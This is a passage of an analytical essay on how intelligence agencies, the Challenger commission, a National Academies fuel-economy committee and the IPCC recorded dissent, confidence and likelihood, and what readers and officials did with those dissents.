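| High | High-quality information, or a question that allows a solid judgment. The judgment can still be wrong. |
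| Moderate | Credible sources and a plausible account, without the quality or corroboration for a higher grade. |
| Low | Questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated information, or serious concerns about the sources. |

Confidence is separate from likelihood. A doctor who hears a patient's symptoms over the phone may think that flu is probable, with low confidence. After examining him, she may still think it is probable, but with higher confidence. The 2015 directive defines "likely" and "probably" as a chance of 55 to 80%. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

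The grades let an agency accept a finding but rate the evidence as weaker than other agencies do, or reject the finding and indicate how strong its own evidence is. A phrase such as "some agencies disagree" does not distinguish between these two kinds of dissent.

However, this works only if the agencies use the grades in the same way, and they don't. In a paper from 2019, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) found that most agencies accepted the three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. Neither the 2007 directive nor the 2015 version defines the levels. The researchers added that most reports seemed to default to "moderate".

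They also doubted that anyone could fully separate the two scales. In their example, analysts predict that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow but say they have low confidence in the prediction. This makes no sense because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty.

### Iran's nuclear programme, 2007

By 2006 some members of Congress feared that the Bush administration was preparing for war with Iran. They required a new estimate by law, and the Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes that they also asked for an unclassified summary, as long as it protected intelligence sources. *CIA Support to Policymakers*, Treverton's (2013) case study for the CIA, reports that the June 2007 draft largely repeated the agencies' 2005 judgment that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. After a large amount of new intelligence arrived, the analysts re-examined everything and considered whether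 Iran had planted the new material. The finished estimate ran to 140 pages with about 1,500 source notes.

The Key Judgments opened with a new assessment, made with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. A footnote defined the programme as weapon design and secret uranium work, excluding the uranium enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian.

The main dissent is in brackets in the second bullet point below that sentence. The agencies had high confidence that the halt had lasted at least several years, but the Energy Department and the Council itself had only moderate confidence that Iran had stopped its entire weapons programme when it stopped those activities.

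The grades are useful here because they record a partial disagreement. Energy and the Council agreed that the known work had stopped, but they were less sure that the agencies knew about all of it. Neither claimed that the programme had continued. The text attributes their doubt to gaps in the intelligence "discussed elsewhere in this Estimate", but the government did not release those pages, so the public learned the grade without the reasons. Oddly, the opening sentence omits the Council's doubt about the scope of the halt, even though the Council managed the whole estimate.

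INR dissented on timing. The majority judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. INR thought this unlikely before 2013 because it foresaw technical and management problems. A policymaker who preferred INR's view would expect to have more time but still face the same threat.

The heads of the agencies approved the estimate on 27 November 2007 and decided to keep it secret. Over the following weekend Bush overruled them, partly because he expected it to leak, and the government published the Key Judgments on 3 December. Stephen Hadley, by then national security adviser, told Treverton that lay readers needed a different text. After Iraq, he felt unable to rewrite it, because Congress would have compared the versions and accused him of manipulation. The published text therefore kept both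 the dissents and an opening sentence written for specialists.

Reactions focused mainly on the opening sentence. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, claimed a "great victory", and Bush later wrote that support for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. Critics took the estimate as evidence that the administration had exaggerated the threat. Phillips (2008) argued in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* that publishing the estimate had set back American efforts to contain Iran.

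None of the reactions that Treverton quotes mentions the caveat from Energy and the Council. John Bolton, Bush's former ambassador to the UN, could have cited it as evidence that two participants, one with expert knowledge of nuclear weapons, doubted that the halt covered everything. He asked instead why the sentence about the halt came first. Other supporters of the administration blamed Fingar and a colleague personally. Treverton quotes only a few reactions, and other critics may have cited the caveat. But it seems that a dissent in the main text of a widely debated summary can still have little influence if the first sentence is surprising enough.

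Treverton traces the order of the sentences to the new standards, which require analysts to explain how a judgment has changed. Policymakers wanted to know how worried they should be about Iran's nuclear work as a whole, and Iran was still openly enriching uranium, the slowest part of making a bomb. Hadley later suggested a pie chart in which the size of each slice would show how much a question mattered to the United States, and a marking would show how much the agencies knew about it. The enrichment slice would have been larger than the one for weapon design. According to JCFA's *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007), Israeli officials already planned for the worst case and concentrated on what Iran could do, because they could only guess at its intentions.

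Intelligence officials repeated the finding about the halt until at least early 2012. The dissenters' caution also looks reasonable in hindsight, because in December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran's coordinated weapons work had ended in 2003 but that some related activities had continued afterwards.

### The origin of COVID-19, 2021 to 2025

The main finding of the COVID-19 assessments was that the agencies disagreed. They completed a 90-day review for President Biden in 2021. ODNI released the main conclusions on 27 August and a longer declassified report on 29 October (ODNI, 2021).

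In ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, the agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon, that Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak, and that it could plausibly have come from either an infected animal or a laboratory incident. They disagreed about which origin was more likely, and two agencies have taken a side since then.

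| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence | When it took this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Infected animal | Low | By August 2021 |
| FBI (unnamed in the 2021 summary) | Laboratory incident | Moderate | By August 2021 |
| Energy Department | Laboratory incident | Low | By early 2023, after new intelligence |
| CIA | Laboratory incident | Low | By January 2025, without new intelligence |
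| Remaining agencies | Undecided | None stated | August 2021 (then including Energy and the CIA) |

In 2021, those who favoured an animal origin pointed to the Chinese officials' lack of foreknowledge and the many ways animals could have infected people. The agency that favoured a laboratory origin pointed to the inherent risk of working on coronaviruses. However, ODNI did not name the agencies, so readers could not tell whether a view came from specialists in biology or from an agency with little relevant expertise.

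Journalists could choose which part of the split to emphasise, as two accurate news reports show. The Washington Examiner's headline, *One US intel agency assesses with 'moderate confidence' COVID emerged from Wuhan*, led with the single agency, although the article's first sentence gave both sides and their confidence levels. CBS News opened its report on the October release with the agencies' admission that they were unlikely to settle the question without new information or more help from China.

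The split also kept Congress interested in the question. The Energy Department's change of view became public in late February 2023, and in March a new law ordered the Director of National Intelligence to declassify all information on possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the pandemic. This is the clearest case here of a decision that followed a visible disagreement, though many legislators had wanted the files for years.

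The resulting report, in June 2023, still showed that the agencies disagreed but was less useful for weighing the two views. ProPublica found that it did not give any agency's confidence level, which had been readers' only indication of how strong each agency thought its evidence was. The report disclosed that the Energy Department and the FBI had reached the same conclusion for "different reasons", but not what those reasons were, and an annex stayed secret. The Los Angeles Times' *COVID-19 origins remain a mystery, declassified report shows* (2023) reported that the agencies also knew of no specific biosafety incident that could have started the pandemic.

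In January 2025 the CIA joined the agencies that thought a laboratory origin for COVID-19 more likely, though it had low confidence in that judgement. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency had no new intelligence and had finished the assessment at the request of the Biden administration and the previous CIA director, William Burns. John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, had it released two days after taking office. The request from Biden's officials makes it harder to dismiss the conclusion as a favour to Trump, but Ratcliffe decided when to publish it.

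### Why the agencies' views cannot simply be counted

In 2021 five US intelligence bodies favoured an animal origin for COVID-19 with low confidence, and one favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence. Counting the bodies gives five to one for an animal origin, and going only by the highest confidence level favours a laboratory origin, but neither method is sound.

In an invented example, a reader starts with even odds between the two origins, and five agencies each have evidence that favours an animal origin by 3 to 2. If the agencies' evidence is independent, the reader multiplies the odds by 3/2 five times and gets about 7.6 to 1, an 88% chance of an animal origin. If all five rely on the same reports, the odds stay at 3 to 2, or 60%, however many agencies agree.

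If a sixth agency offers separate evidence that favours a laboratory origin by 3 to 1, the chance of an animal origin falls to about 72% in the independent case and to 33% in the shared case. The vote is five to one in both cases, but an animal origin is more likely in the first and a laboratory origin in the second.

The real agencies, including the FBI, were probably closer to the shared case. They attributed their differences largely to how they weighed intelligence reports and scientific publications, which suggests that they were reading much of the same material. If the FBI had no separate evidence, its moderate grade shows only that it trusted the shared material more than the others did, or that it used a looser definition of "moderate".

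A confidence level cannot serve as the missing weight either, because it has no number attached and does not indicate how probable the agency thinks its answer is. "Most likely" could mean 51% or 90%. ODNI made the probability harder to judge in the 2021 summary by reporting that most agencies assessed "with low confidence" that the virus "probably" was not genetically engineered. The directive forbids analysts to combine confidence and likelihood in this way.

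The later changes of view also differ in value. The Energy Department had new intelligence, so its change might give outsiders reason to update, depending on what that intelligence was. The CIA had only reconsidered the intelligence it already had, but its change brought the number of agencies favouring a laboratory origin to three, which could look like growing evidence. The "different reasons" of the Energy Department and the FBI are also ambiguous. Two separate lines of evidence would strengthen the case for a laboratory origin, but if each agency had examined and rejected the other's evidence, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

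Treverton describes a format that would avoid some of these problems. In a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union, the agencies put four scenarios for the next year on one page, gave each a rough probability, and discussed the most likely one no more than the others. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, whose study he cites, looked at 379 declassified estimates and found no other example of this format. Treverton thinks analysts should state probabilities even when their confidence is low. On COVID-19, this would have shown whether the agencies were far apart or just slightly above and below 50%.

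### Venezuela and the Tren de Aragua gang, 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The act applies in a declared war or when a foreign government attempts an invasion or "predatory incursion". His proclamation asserted that Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang.

The National Intelligence Council examined that claim in a memorandum dated 7 April. The agencies judged that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts agreed but added a partial dissent, which appeared in the text beside the majority's view. They thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies to destabilise other countries. The FBI's view was closer to the proclamation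 than the majority's was, but claiming that some officials helped the gang is weaker than claiming that the government directed it, so citing the FBI as rejecting the majority's finding overstates its dissent.

The memorandum came three weeks after the proclamation, so the printed dissent cannot have prompted the decision. The dissent also did not decide the first major court ruling. On 1 May Fernando Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, held that the president had exceeded his authority under the act because the conduct described in the proclamation was neither an invasion nor a predatory incursion. He declined to examine whether Maduro directed the gang, since he thought courts could not test that claim. The government appealed. The memorandum became public four days after the ruling, through a freedom of information request.

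In mid-May Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the Council's acting chairman and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics thought she was punishing the pair for the majority's judgment. If the critics are right, analysts now have a reason to soften a majority view that contradicts the president, and printing dissents prominently would not reveal that they had done so. Analysts can complain to the ombuds, who under the directive operates independently but reports to one of the director's deputies.

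## Two dissents printed in appendices: the Challenger inquiry and US fuel economy

Much of what officials did with the intelligence dissents is still secret, but two public inquiries left a fuller record. In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman wrote an appendix to the report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In 2002 two members of a National Academies committee wrote an appendix rejecting the committee's estimate of how many people had died because cars had become lighter. Feynman's appendix became famous, but the other is little known outside transport policy.

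### How Feynman's report became an appendix

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas leaked through and burned into the fuel tank. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, and Feynman joined it. The story of the appendix comes mainly from a published talk by Feynman (1987), and Rogers might have told it differently.

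Feynman wanted to know whether the failure to pass bad news upwards was limited to the boosters, so he also looked into the main engines and the flight computers. He sent his findings to Al Keel, the commission's executive officer, who said he would show them to everybody. Feynman later learned that none of the other members he asked had seen them. Once they had, some felt strongly that the findings belonged in the main report. But by then the members were spending their meetings on punctuation and the colour of the cover, and somebody would have had to rewrite his text to match the rest. Feynman settled for an appendix. Keel then crossed out whole sections of it as repetition.

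Feynman's sharper quarrel with the commission was over a tenth recommendation. Rogers wanted the report to say that NASA should continue to receive the support of the administration and the nation. Feynman objected that the members had never discussed it. The recommendation also reminded him of a NASA briefing paper that called the weakness of the seals "most critical" and concluded, further down the page, that it was safe to keep flying. Rogers told him the others had outvoted him. Feynman telephoned three of them, and two had never heard of a tenth recommendation. He sent a telegram asking Rogers to take his name off the report unless the commission dropped the recommendation and printed his appendix without further cuts. They compromised on a concluding thought, in which the commission "urges" support for NASA instead of strongly recommending it.

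Feynman signed the main report, and in Appendix F he contradicted NASA's managers, so the appendix is not quite a dissent from the commission. The only trace in print of his one real dissent from his colleagues is a milder verb, and readers could not tell from the sentence that a member had threatened to withdraw over it. He could make that threat because he did not work for anyone with a stake in the outcome, whereas Sally Ride, the astronaut on the commission, still worked for NASA, and General Donald Kutyna served in the Air Force.

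### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman's appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, opens with a disagreement inside NASA about the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman compared both figures with experience. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. For mature designs, the failure rate was perhaps 1 in 50. Special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but Feynman thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that those rockets were uncrewed, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant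 that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Feynman made his own estimate of the risk from the main engines, which was very different from the numbers others gave him. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that was at least one surprise in 500 uses of an engine. Each shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures. He concluded that the risk to a flight was at least 1 in 500, before counting the faults that NASA knew about and had not fixed.

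| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers gave estimates closer to those of NASA's managers than to those of the engineers at Marshall, although popular accounts describe a split between engineers and managers. At Marshall, Feynman also asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote something close to 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him he said 1 in 100,000. The group was too small to count as a survey, but all four people knew the same engine.

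The appendix is most persuasive on how the managers became so confident. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode either, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others, so officials could not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

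NASA had treated cracks in the engines' turbine blades in much the same way. It originally wanted two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it would allow in use. It then applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines, and later accepted test runs only as long as the time allowed in use. Inspectors had already found a crack at the resulting limit of 1,375 seconds. Feynman praised the people who checked the flight software, because a separate group tried to find faults in it and treated every late error as serious. This praise makes his criticism of the boosters and engines more believable.

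### The shuttle's record

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is about one loss per 68 missions. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. NASA later estimated the risk at about 1 in 90 for the last missions and roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest, which is worse than the engineers had thought.

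The engineers' overall figure was about right, but two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any steady risk between about 1 in 20 and 1 in 550. They are even weaker evidence about the engines, because no engine failure ever destroyed a shuttle. If the engineers' 1 in 200 for the engines had been correct, there would still have been about a 50% chance of flying 135 times without such a loss. Columbia broke up because foam from the external tank had knocked a hole in its wing, and Feynman mentioned in 1986 that nobody had studied the tank or the orbiter as he had studied the engines.

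### Fame, ice water and the document

Feynman was on television long before his appendix was published. At a public hearing on 11 February 1986, he clamped a piece of O-ring rubber, put it in ice water and showed that it did not spring back. The temperature at Challenger's launch had been 29°F, compared with 53°F at the coldest earlier launch. The New York Times then explained what the demonstration meant. Kutyna had given Feynman the idea by asking what cold does to rubber, and Feynman later said that he had received a lot of credit for it.

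The commission published its main report on a Monday in June, before the appendices. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* (1986) reported both estimates that week, along with Feynman's charge that NASA had exaggerated safety "to the point of fantasy". Feynman thought his press conference on the Tuesday was popular because someone had leaked his quarrel with Rogers, and most of the questions were about the quarrel. Many people probably heard of the 1 in 100 estimate from newspaper coverage of Feynman rather than from the appendix.

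People later read Feynman's appendix on its own. In March 1988 an engineer named Willie Smith emailed all of it to a contact who followed computer risks, recommending it for its lessons on building software and other systems. Much later, the Motherboard article *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* retold it along with stories from Feynman's last memoir.

Ullian's case is a rough comparison. He had already given senior people at NASA his estimate of 1 in 100 during an argument over whether the shuttle needed explosive charges to destroy it if it fell towards a city. They answered with 1 in 100,000. The same estimate drew far more attention when Feynman published it, but he was a Nobel laureate writing after seven deaths. His fame and his ice-water demonstration probably account for most of the early attention, though they explain less well why an engineer was still passing on the full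 text two years later.

### How the fuel economy committee counted deaths

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy standards in 1975, after the oil crisis. Each manufacturer's new vehicles must average a set number of miles per gallon (mpg). By 2001 the requirement was 27.5 for cars and 20.7 for light trucks, a class that includes minivans and sport utility vehicles. Congress had barred the Department of Transportation from changing or studying the standards since 1996, and then asked the National Academies to evaluate them. The National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, set up a committee, which had less than five months for its analysis. The committee released an early version in July 2001 and the final report, *Effectiveness and Impact of Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Standards*, in 2002.

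All but two members concluded that making cars smaller and lighter in the late 1970s and early 1980s probably caused an additional 1,300 to 2,600 road deaths in 1993. They did not attribute all these deaths to the standards. The Transportation Research Board, another part of the Academies, explained in a summary that some people had switched to smaller cars to save on fuel.

The figures came from a 1997 study by Charles Kahane of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Kahane used regression to estimate the effect of vehicle weight on fatal crashes of vehicles from model years 1985 to 1993, holding constant the driver's age and sex and whether the crash happened in a city or the country. He estimated that making every car 100 pounds lighter would have caused about 300 more deaths in 1993, with a standard error of 44. He also estimated that making every light truck 100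 pounds lighter would have saved about 30 lives, with a standard error of 30, because lighter trucks do less damage to other people.

The committee then scaled this up. Cars on the road in 1976 had been about 700 pounds heavier than those of 1993, and light trucks about 300 pounds heavier. At 300 deaths per 100 pounds, the lighter cars account for 2,100 deaths, and subtracting about 100 lives saved by the lighter trucks leaves 2,000. The range of 1,300 to 2,600 is the 95% confidence interval around that figure. Kahane's standard errors alone produce an interval of almost exactly this width, so it covers chance variation in the data but not the possibility, which the two dissenters thought was the case, that his regression did not compare like with like.

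### Greene and Keller's objections

David Greene, a transport researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Maryann Keller, a car industry analyst, thought nobody could measure the effect of fuel economy on safety. Better fuel economy might be slightly harmful, beneficial or neutral. In their appendix, printed by the National Research Council, they accept that when two vehicles of different weights collide, the people in the lighter one usually fare worse. In a head-on crash the sudden changes in speed depend on the masses:

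Δv₁ / Δv₂ = m₂ / m₁

The risk of death rises with roughly the fourth power of Δv, so if the other vehicle weighs twice as much as yours, your risk is about 2⁴, or 16, times that of its occupants. If both vehicles lose 10% of their weight, the risk ratio stays the same. The extra risk comes from the difference in weight, so the physics does not show that a lighter fleet is dangerous.

Greene and Keller then applied Kahane's estimates to a 10% cut in the weight of all cars and light trucks, and Kahane confirmed that they had interpreted his model correctly.

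| Type of crash | Change in deaths, lighter cars | Change in deaths, lighter trucks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle (rollovers and fixed objects) | +555 | +275 | +830 |
| With other road users | +467 | −451 | +16 |
| All | +1,022 | −176 | +846 |

The effects cancel out in collisions with other road users. Nearly all the predicted deaths come from single-vehicle crashes, the part of Kahane's results that Greene and Keller distrusted. In NHTSA's frontal crash tests of 2001 cars, heavier cars did not score better than light ones. The agency's measure of stability, a vehicle's track width divided by twice the height of its centre of gravity, did not vary with weight among cars or among trucks. A heavy vehicle is more likely to knock down a tree that would stop a light one, but even on a generous assumption this explained only about 100 deaths a year.

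They suspected that drivers accounted for the rest. Younger people tend to drive smaller cars, and small cars are more common in cities. In studies they cite, the road user was a major factor in about 95% of crashes and the vehicle in about 10%, so a small error in adjusting for drivers could look like a large effect of weight. Kahane also could not separate the effect of weight from that of size, because heavy cars were nearly always big. Replacing steel with aluminium can make a car lighter without reducing the crush space that protects the people inside.

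Finally, Greene and Keller ran their own regression on US road deaths from 1966 to 1999. They compared yearly changes in deaths with yearly changes in fuel economy, the size of the economy and the national speed limit. Comparing changes keeps two long-term trends from seeming related only because both are trends. A 1% gain in mpg was associated with about 0.11% fewer deaths, but if there were no link, chance would produce a result at least that large two times in three.

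The dissenters' test was too weak to contradict the majority. The majority's estimate of 2,000 additional deaths was about 5% of all road deaths in 1993, and fuel economy on the road had risen by about 44% since 1975. Together these figures imply that a 1% gain in mpg went with about 0.14% more deaths. The dissenters' estimate has a standard error of about 0.28, too large to distinguish the majority's figure from zero. The dissenters claimed only that national totals cannot reveal a clear relationship, which was correct.

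### The majority's reply

An earlier review supported the dissenters. In 1996 eight experts assembled by the National Research Council wrote that Kahane's draft went "a long way" towards the study that the Academies had requested, but they declined to endorse its numbers. The majority of the fuel economy committee answered that Kahane had dealt with many of the objections in his final version and that his results had hardly changed. Other studies, including earlier ones by NHTSA, had found similar effects. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the studies all had the same trouble separating the effects of drivers from those of cars.

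The majority could have given a better answer on collisions. Between 1976 and 1993 cars lost more than twice as much weight as light trucks, so the equal cut in the dissenters' table never happened. On Kahane's figures, about half of the 300 deaths for every 100 pounds came from collisions between cars and light trucks, where unequal weight matters most. To some extent the two sides were answering different questions, since the majority had estimated the deaths resulting from the changes manufacturers actually made, while Greene and Keller had asked what would happen if every vehicle became lighter together.

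The majority and the dissenters also disagreed about what manufacturers would do next. The National Research Council's *Impact of a More Fuel-Efficient Fleet*, a chapter of the same report, reports that carmakers told the committee they would meet much higher standards partly by cutting vehicles' weight, and probably their size. The majority recognised that the companies might be biased, but the companies had done this in the 1970s.

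The committee made this dissent hard to miss, going further than the Academies' rule on dissents required. It wrote "all but two members" in its summary and described the dissent in a footnote on the same page. It mentioned the disagreement again in two chapters and answered it in one.

### What politicians and lobbyists did with the report

In July 2001, someone leaked a draft of the summary to the New York Times. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Leaked Study on CAFE*, the newspaper reported that the government could raise the standards without harming safety, and supporters of higher standards seized on the story. The institute, which opposes the standards, pointed to the deaths instead.

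Legislators could question members of the committee in person when they appeared before two Senate committees on 2 August (U.S. Senate, 2002). The day before, the House had voted on its bill, which would have cut the fuel used by light trucks by 5 billion gallons over several years and required NHTSA to develop standards based on weight (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Negotiators for the two chambers agreed on the 5-billion-gallon cut in September 2002, but the bill did not become law.

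Outside Congress, people judged the dissent partly by who had written it. In *Does CAFE Kill?*, Evans called Greene "an environmental zealot" and pointed out that the only two committee members who belonged to the National Academies had sided with the majority. Evans, a traffic safety researcher whose work Greene and Keller cite, also answered their arguments. But he told his audience that the standards themselves had contributed to 1,300 to 2,600 deaths a year, although the committee's estimate was for 1993 and covered all downsizing, whatever its cause. The economist Charles Lave, who had sat on the committee, took nearly the opposite message from the report. In *A New CAFE*, he wrote that the committee had found that improvements could both save fuel and enhance safety.

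### How NHTSA used both views

NHTSA had staff who could check a regression, and it had a reason to have them do so. In 1992 a federal appeals court had faulted the agency for not properly addressing the claim that its standards caused deaths, in a case included in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEIs CAFE Litigation* (2011). The whole fuel economy committee, including the dissenters, now wanted more research and recommended that NHTSA repeat the 1997 analysis with current data.

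Kahane did so for model years 1991 to 1999. Outsiders could respond, and the campaign group Public Citizen did in *Comments on NHTSA Technical Report, Vehicle Weight, Fatality Risk and Crash Compatibility*. Kahane again found more deaths with lighter cars, but he still had not separated weight from size.

In 2006 NHTSA began setting targets for light trucks based on their footprint, the area between the wheels, and later did the same for cars. Smaller vehicles must meet stricter targets, so a manufacturer gains little by shrinking a model but still benefits from making it lighter at the same size. In a later rule, NHTSA (2009) began its chronology of the reform with the Academies' report, in which the committee had suggested targets based on vehicle attributes, with weight as the main example. NHTSA's choice of size instead discouraged the downsizing that worried the majority and left manufacturers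 free to use the lighter materials that Greene and Keller thought harmless.

In 2012 Kahane published an analysis of newer vehicles that held footprint constant. Only the lighter half of cars showed a statistically significant effect, about 1.6% more deaths for each 100 pounds removed. The estimate for the heaviest light trucks was a decrease in deaths, but this could have been due to chance. When the government issued standards that year, it assumed that manufacturers would remove weight mostly from heavier vehicles, and officials expected almost no net change in deaths. By 2018 NHTSA's updated estimates showed no significant effect for any class of vehicle.

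These results support Greene and Keller's view of the future, because they indicate that manufacturers can make vehicles lighter with little or no increase in deaths if they keep the size the same and start with the heaviest vehicles. The results do not refute the majority's estimate for 1993, because cars had become both smaller and lighter by then, and the estimate could hold whichever change did the harm. Between 1977 and 1980, the average car's wheelbase shrank from 110 inches to 103 and its weight fell by more than 800 pounds.

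NHTSA's methods remained controversial. Van Auken, an analyst at Dynamic Research, argued in a report for California's air regulator, CARB, that correcting one error in NHTSA's model could halve the deaths it predicted from a proposed standard. When the government proposed looser standards in 2018, the argument was largely about how car prices would affect sales and how much people would drive. Synapse Energy Economics' *Effects of the Draft CAFE Standard Rule on Vehicle Safety* argued that the agencies had even the direction of the effect on sales wrong.

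### Readers with a duty to answer

Appendix F had no reader like NHTSA. NASA's engineers could follow all of it, but many already agreed with Feynman, and the managers he criticised had less reason to dwell on it. He ended by asking NASA's officials to be realistic and frank about the shuttle, but did not request a particular study that someone would have to deliver. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, investigators found that foam had struck the shuttle on many flights and that NASA had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem because the vehicles kept returning safely. Feynman had described the same reasoning about the O-rings 17 years earlier, in an appendix well known inside and outside NASA.

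Greene and Keller may not deserve credit for NHTSA's better record. The agency redid its analysis because the full committee had asked it to, and the case for separating weight from size was at least ten years old, since the Academies had raised it in 1992. Carmakers and campaigners on both sides would have kept pressing NHTSA on safety even without the dissent.

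## Sea-level rise in the reports of the UN climate panel

NHTSA read the fuel economy report only after the experts had finished it, whereas the governments that use the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also approve them line by line. Governments are the panel's members, and every few years they recruit scientists to assess the published research on climate change. One question the panel has to answer is how fast the polar ice sheets could raise the sea. Its 2007 summary covered the worst possibilities in a written qualification, and its 2021 summary also showed them as a separate line on a graph.

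### Who agrees to what

The IPCC (2013) distinguishes "acceptance" from "approval" in its rules of procedure. Scientists write the chapters and remain responsible for them. Governments accept each report as a balanced whole without discussing every line, but they discuss every line of the Summary for Policymakers before approving it. The scientists check that the summary agrees with the chapters, so in practice each sentence in it needs the consent of both groups.

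The panel's rules on differing views depend on who disagrees. In scientific disputes, lead authors must identify "disparate views" that have significant scientific or technical support and give the arguments for them. They must also record valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Review editors, who oversee the handling of reviewers' comments, must ensure that an annex describes any significant differences that remain. These rules do not guarantee that a minority view will appear in the summary.

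Under its governing principles, the IPCC (2013) tries to reach consensus on a report and, if it can't, explains the differing views and records them at a government's request. *Aspiring to consensus*, a talk by the panel's chair (Skea, 2025), gives two examples from the 2007 summary on cutting emissions. Austria "could not agree" with a sentence about the possible share of nuclear power, and a footnote says so without giving a reason. Tuvalu objected to the claim that forest projects have low costs. Its footnote is more useful because it cites the page of the report that contradicts the claim, so readers can check the objection.

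### Confidence and likelihood

The panel grades its findings on two scales, confidence and likelihood. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the version that authors used from then on in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and authors choose one by judging how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree. Each likelihood term stands for a fixed range of probability.

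| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A "likely" range leaves up to one chance in three that the true value lies outside it. That may be fine for describing the climate, but an engineer designing a flood barrier would also want to know about the values outside the range.

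In 2007 the confidence scale also consisted of probabilities, and "high confidence" meant about 8 chances in 10 of being right. Outside reviewers asked what the second scale added. Someone could have very high confidence that a pair of fair dice is extremely unlikely to show two sixes, but it is simpler to call the result extremely unlikely. The panel's three working groups also used the scales differently. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the new guidance was meant to make their practice consistent.

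Confidence on this scale depends partly on agreement, unlike the grades in the intelligence estimates, which mostly reflect the quality of the sources. When experts disagree about a finding, its grade falls. The lower grade is a warning to readers, but they can't learn from it what the dissenting experts think. As in the intelligence estimates, low confidence doesn't mean that an outcome is improbable.

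### The range of 2007

The 2007 summary gave a range of sea-level rise for each of six emissions scenarios. Together the ranges ran from 0.18 to 0.59 m by the 2090s, relative to 1980–1999. The table heading described each as a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

Ice sheets lose ice by melting at the surface, which models could simulate, and by flowing into the sea. Glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently sped up. In its technical summary, the IPCC (2007) listed the lack of models of the processes behind large, rapid changes as a key uncertainty.

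The table included some of the effect of ice flow. In the chapter behind it, the IPCC (2007) assumed that the recent contribution from faster flow, about 0.3 mm a year, would continue unchanged. It also tried two other assumptions. If the acceleration faded, the sea would rise 0.02 m less. If it grew in step with global temperature, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 m. The IPCC stressed that it could not assess the likelihood of any of the three. The table nevertheless used the first assumption. The third appeared in the text below the table, followed in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* by the warning "Larger values cannot be excluded".

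Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer in the German delegation, described the approval meeting in a 2007 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. He added up the central estimates for the warmest scenario: 28 cm from the expansion of warming water, 12 cm from glaciers, minus 3 cm from the surface of the ice sheets, where extra snowfall outweighed melting, and 3 cm from faster ice-sheet flow. The total was 40 cm, with no net contribution from the ice sheets.

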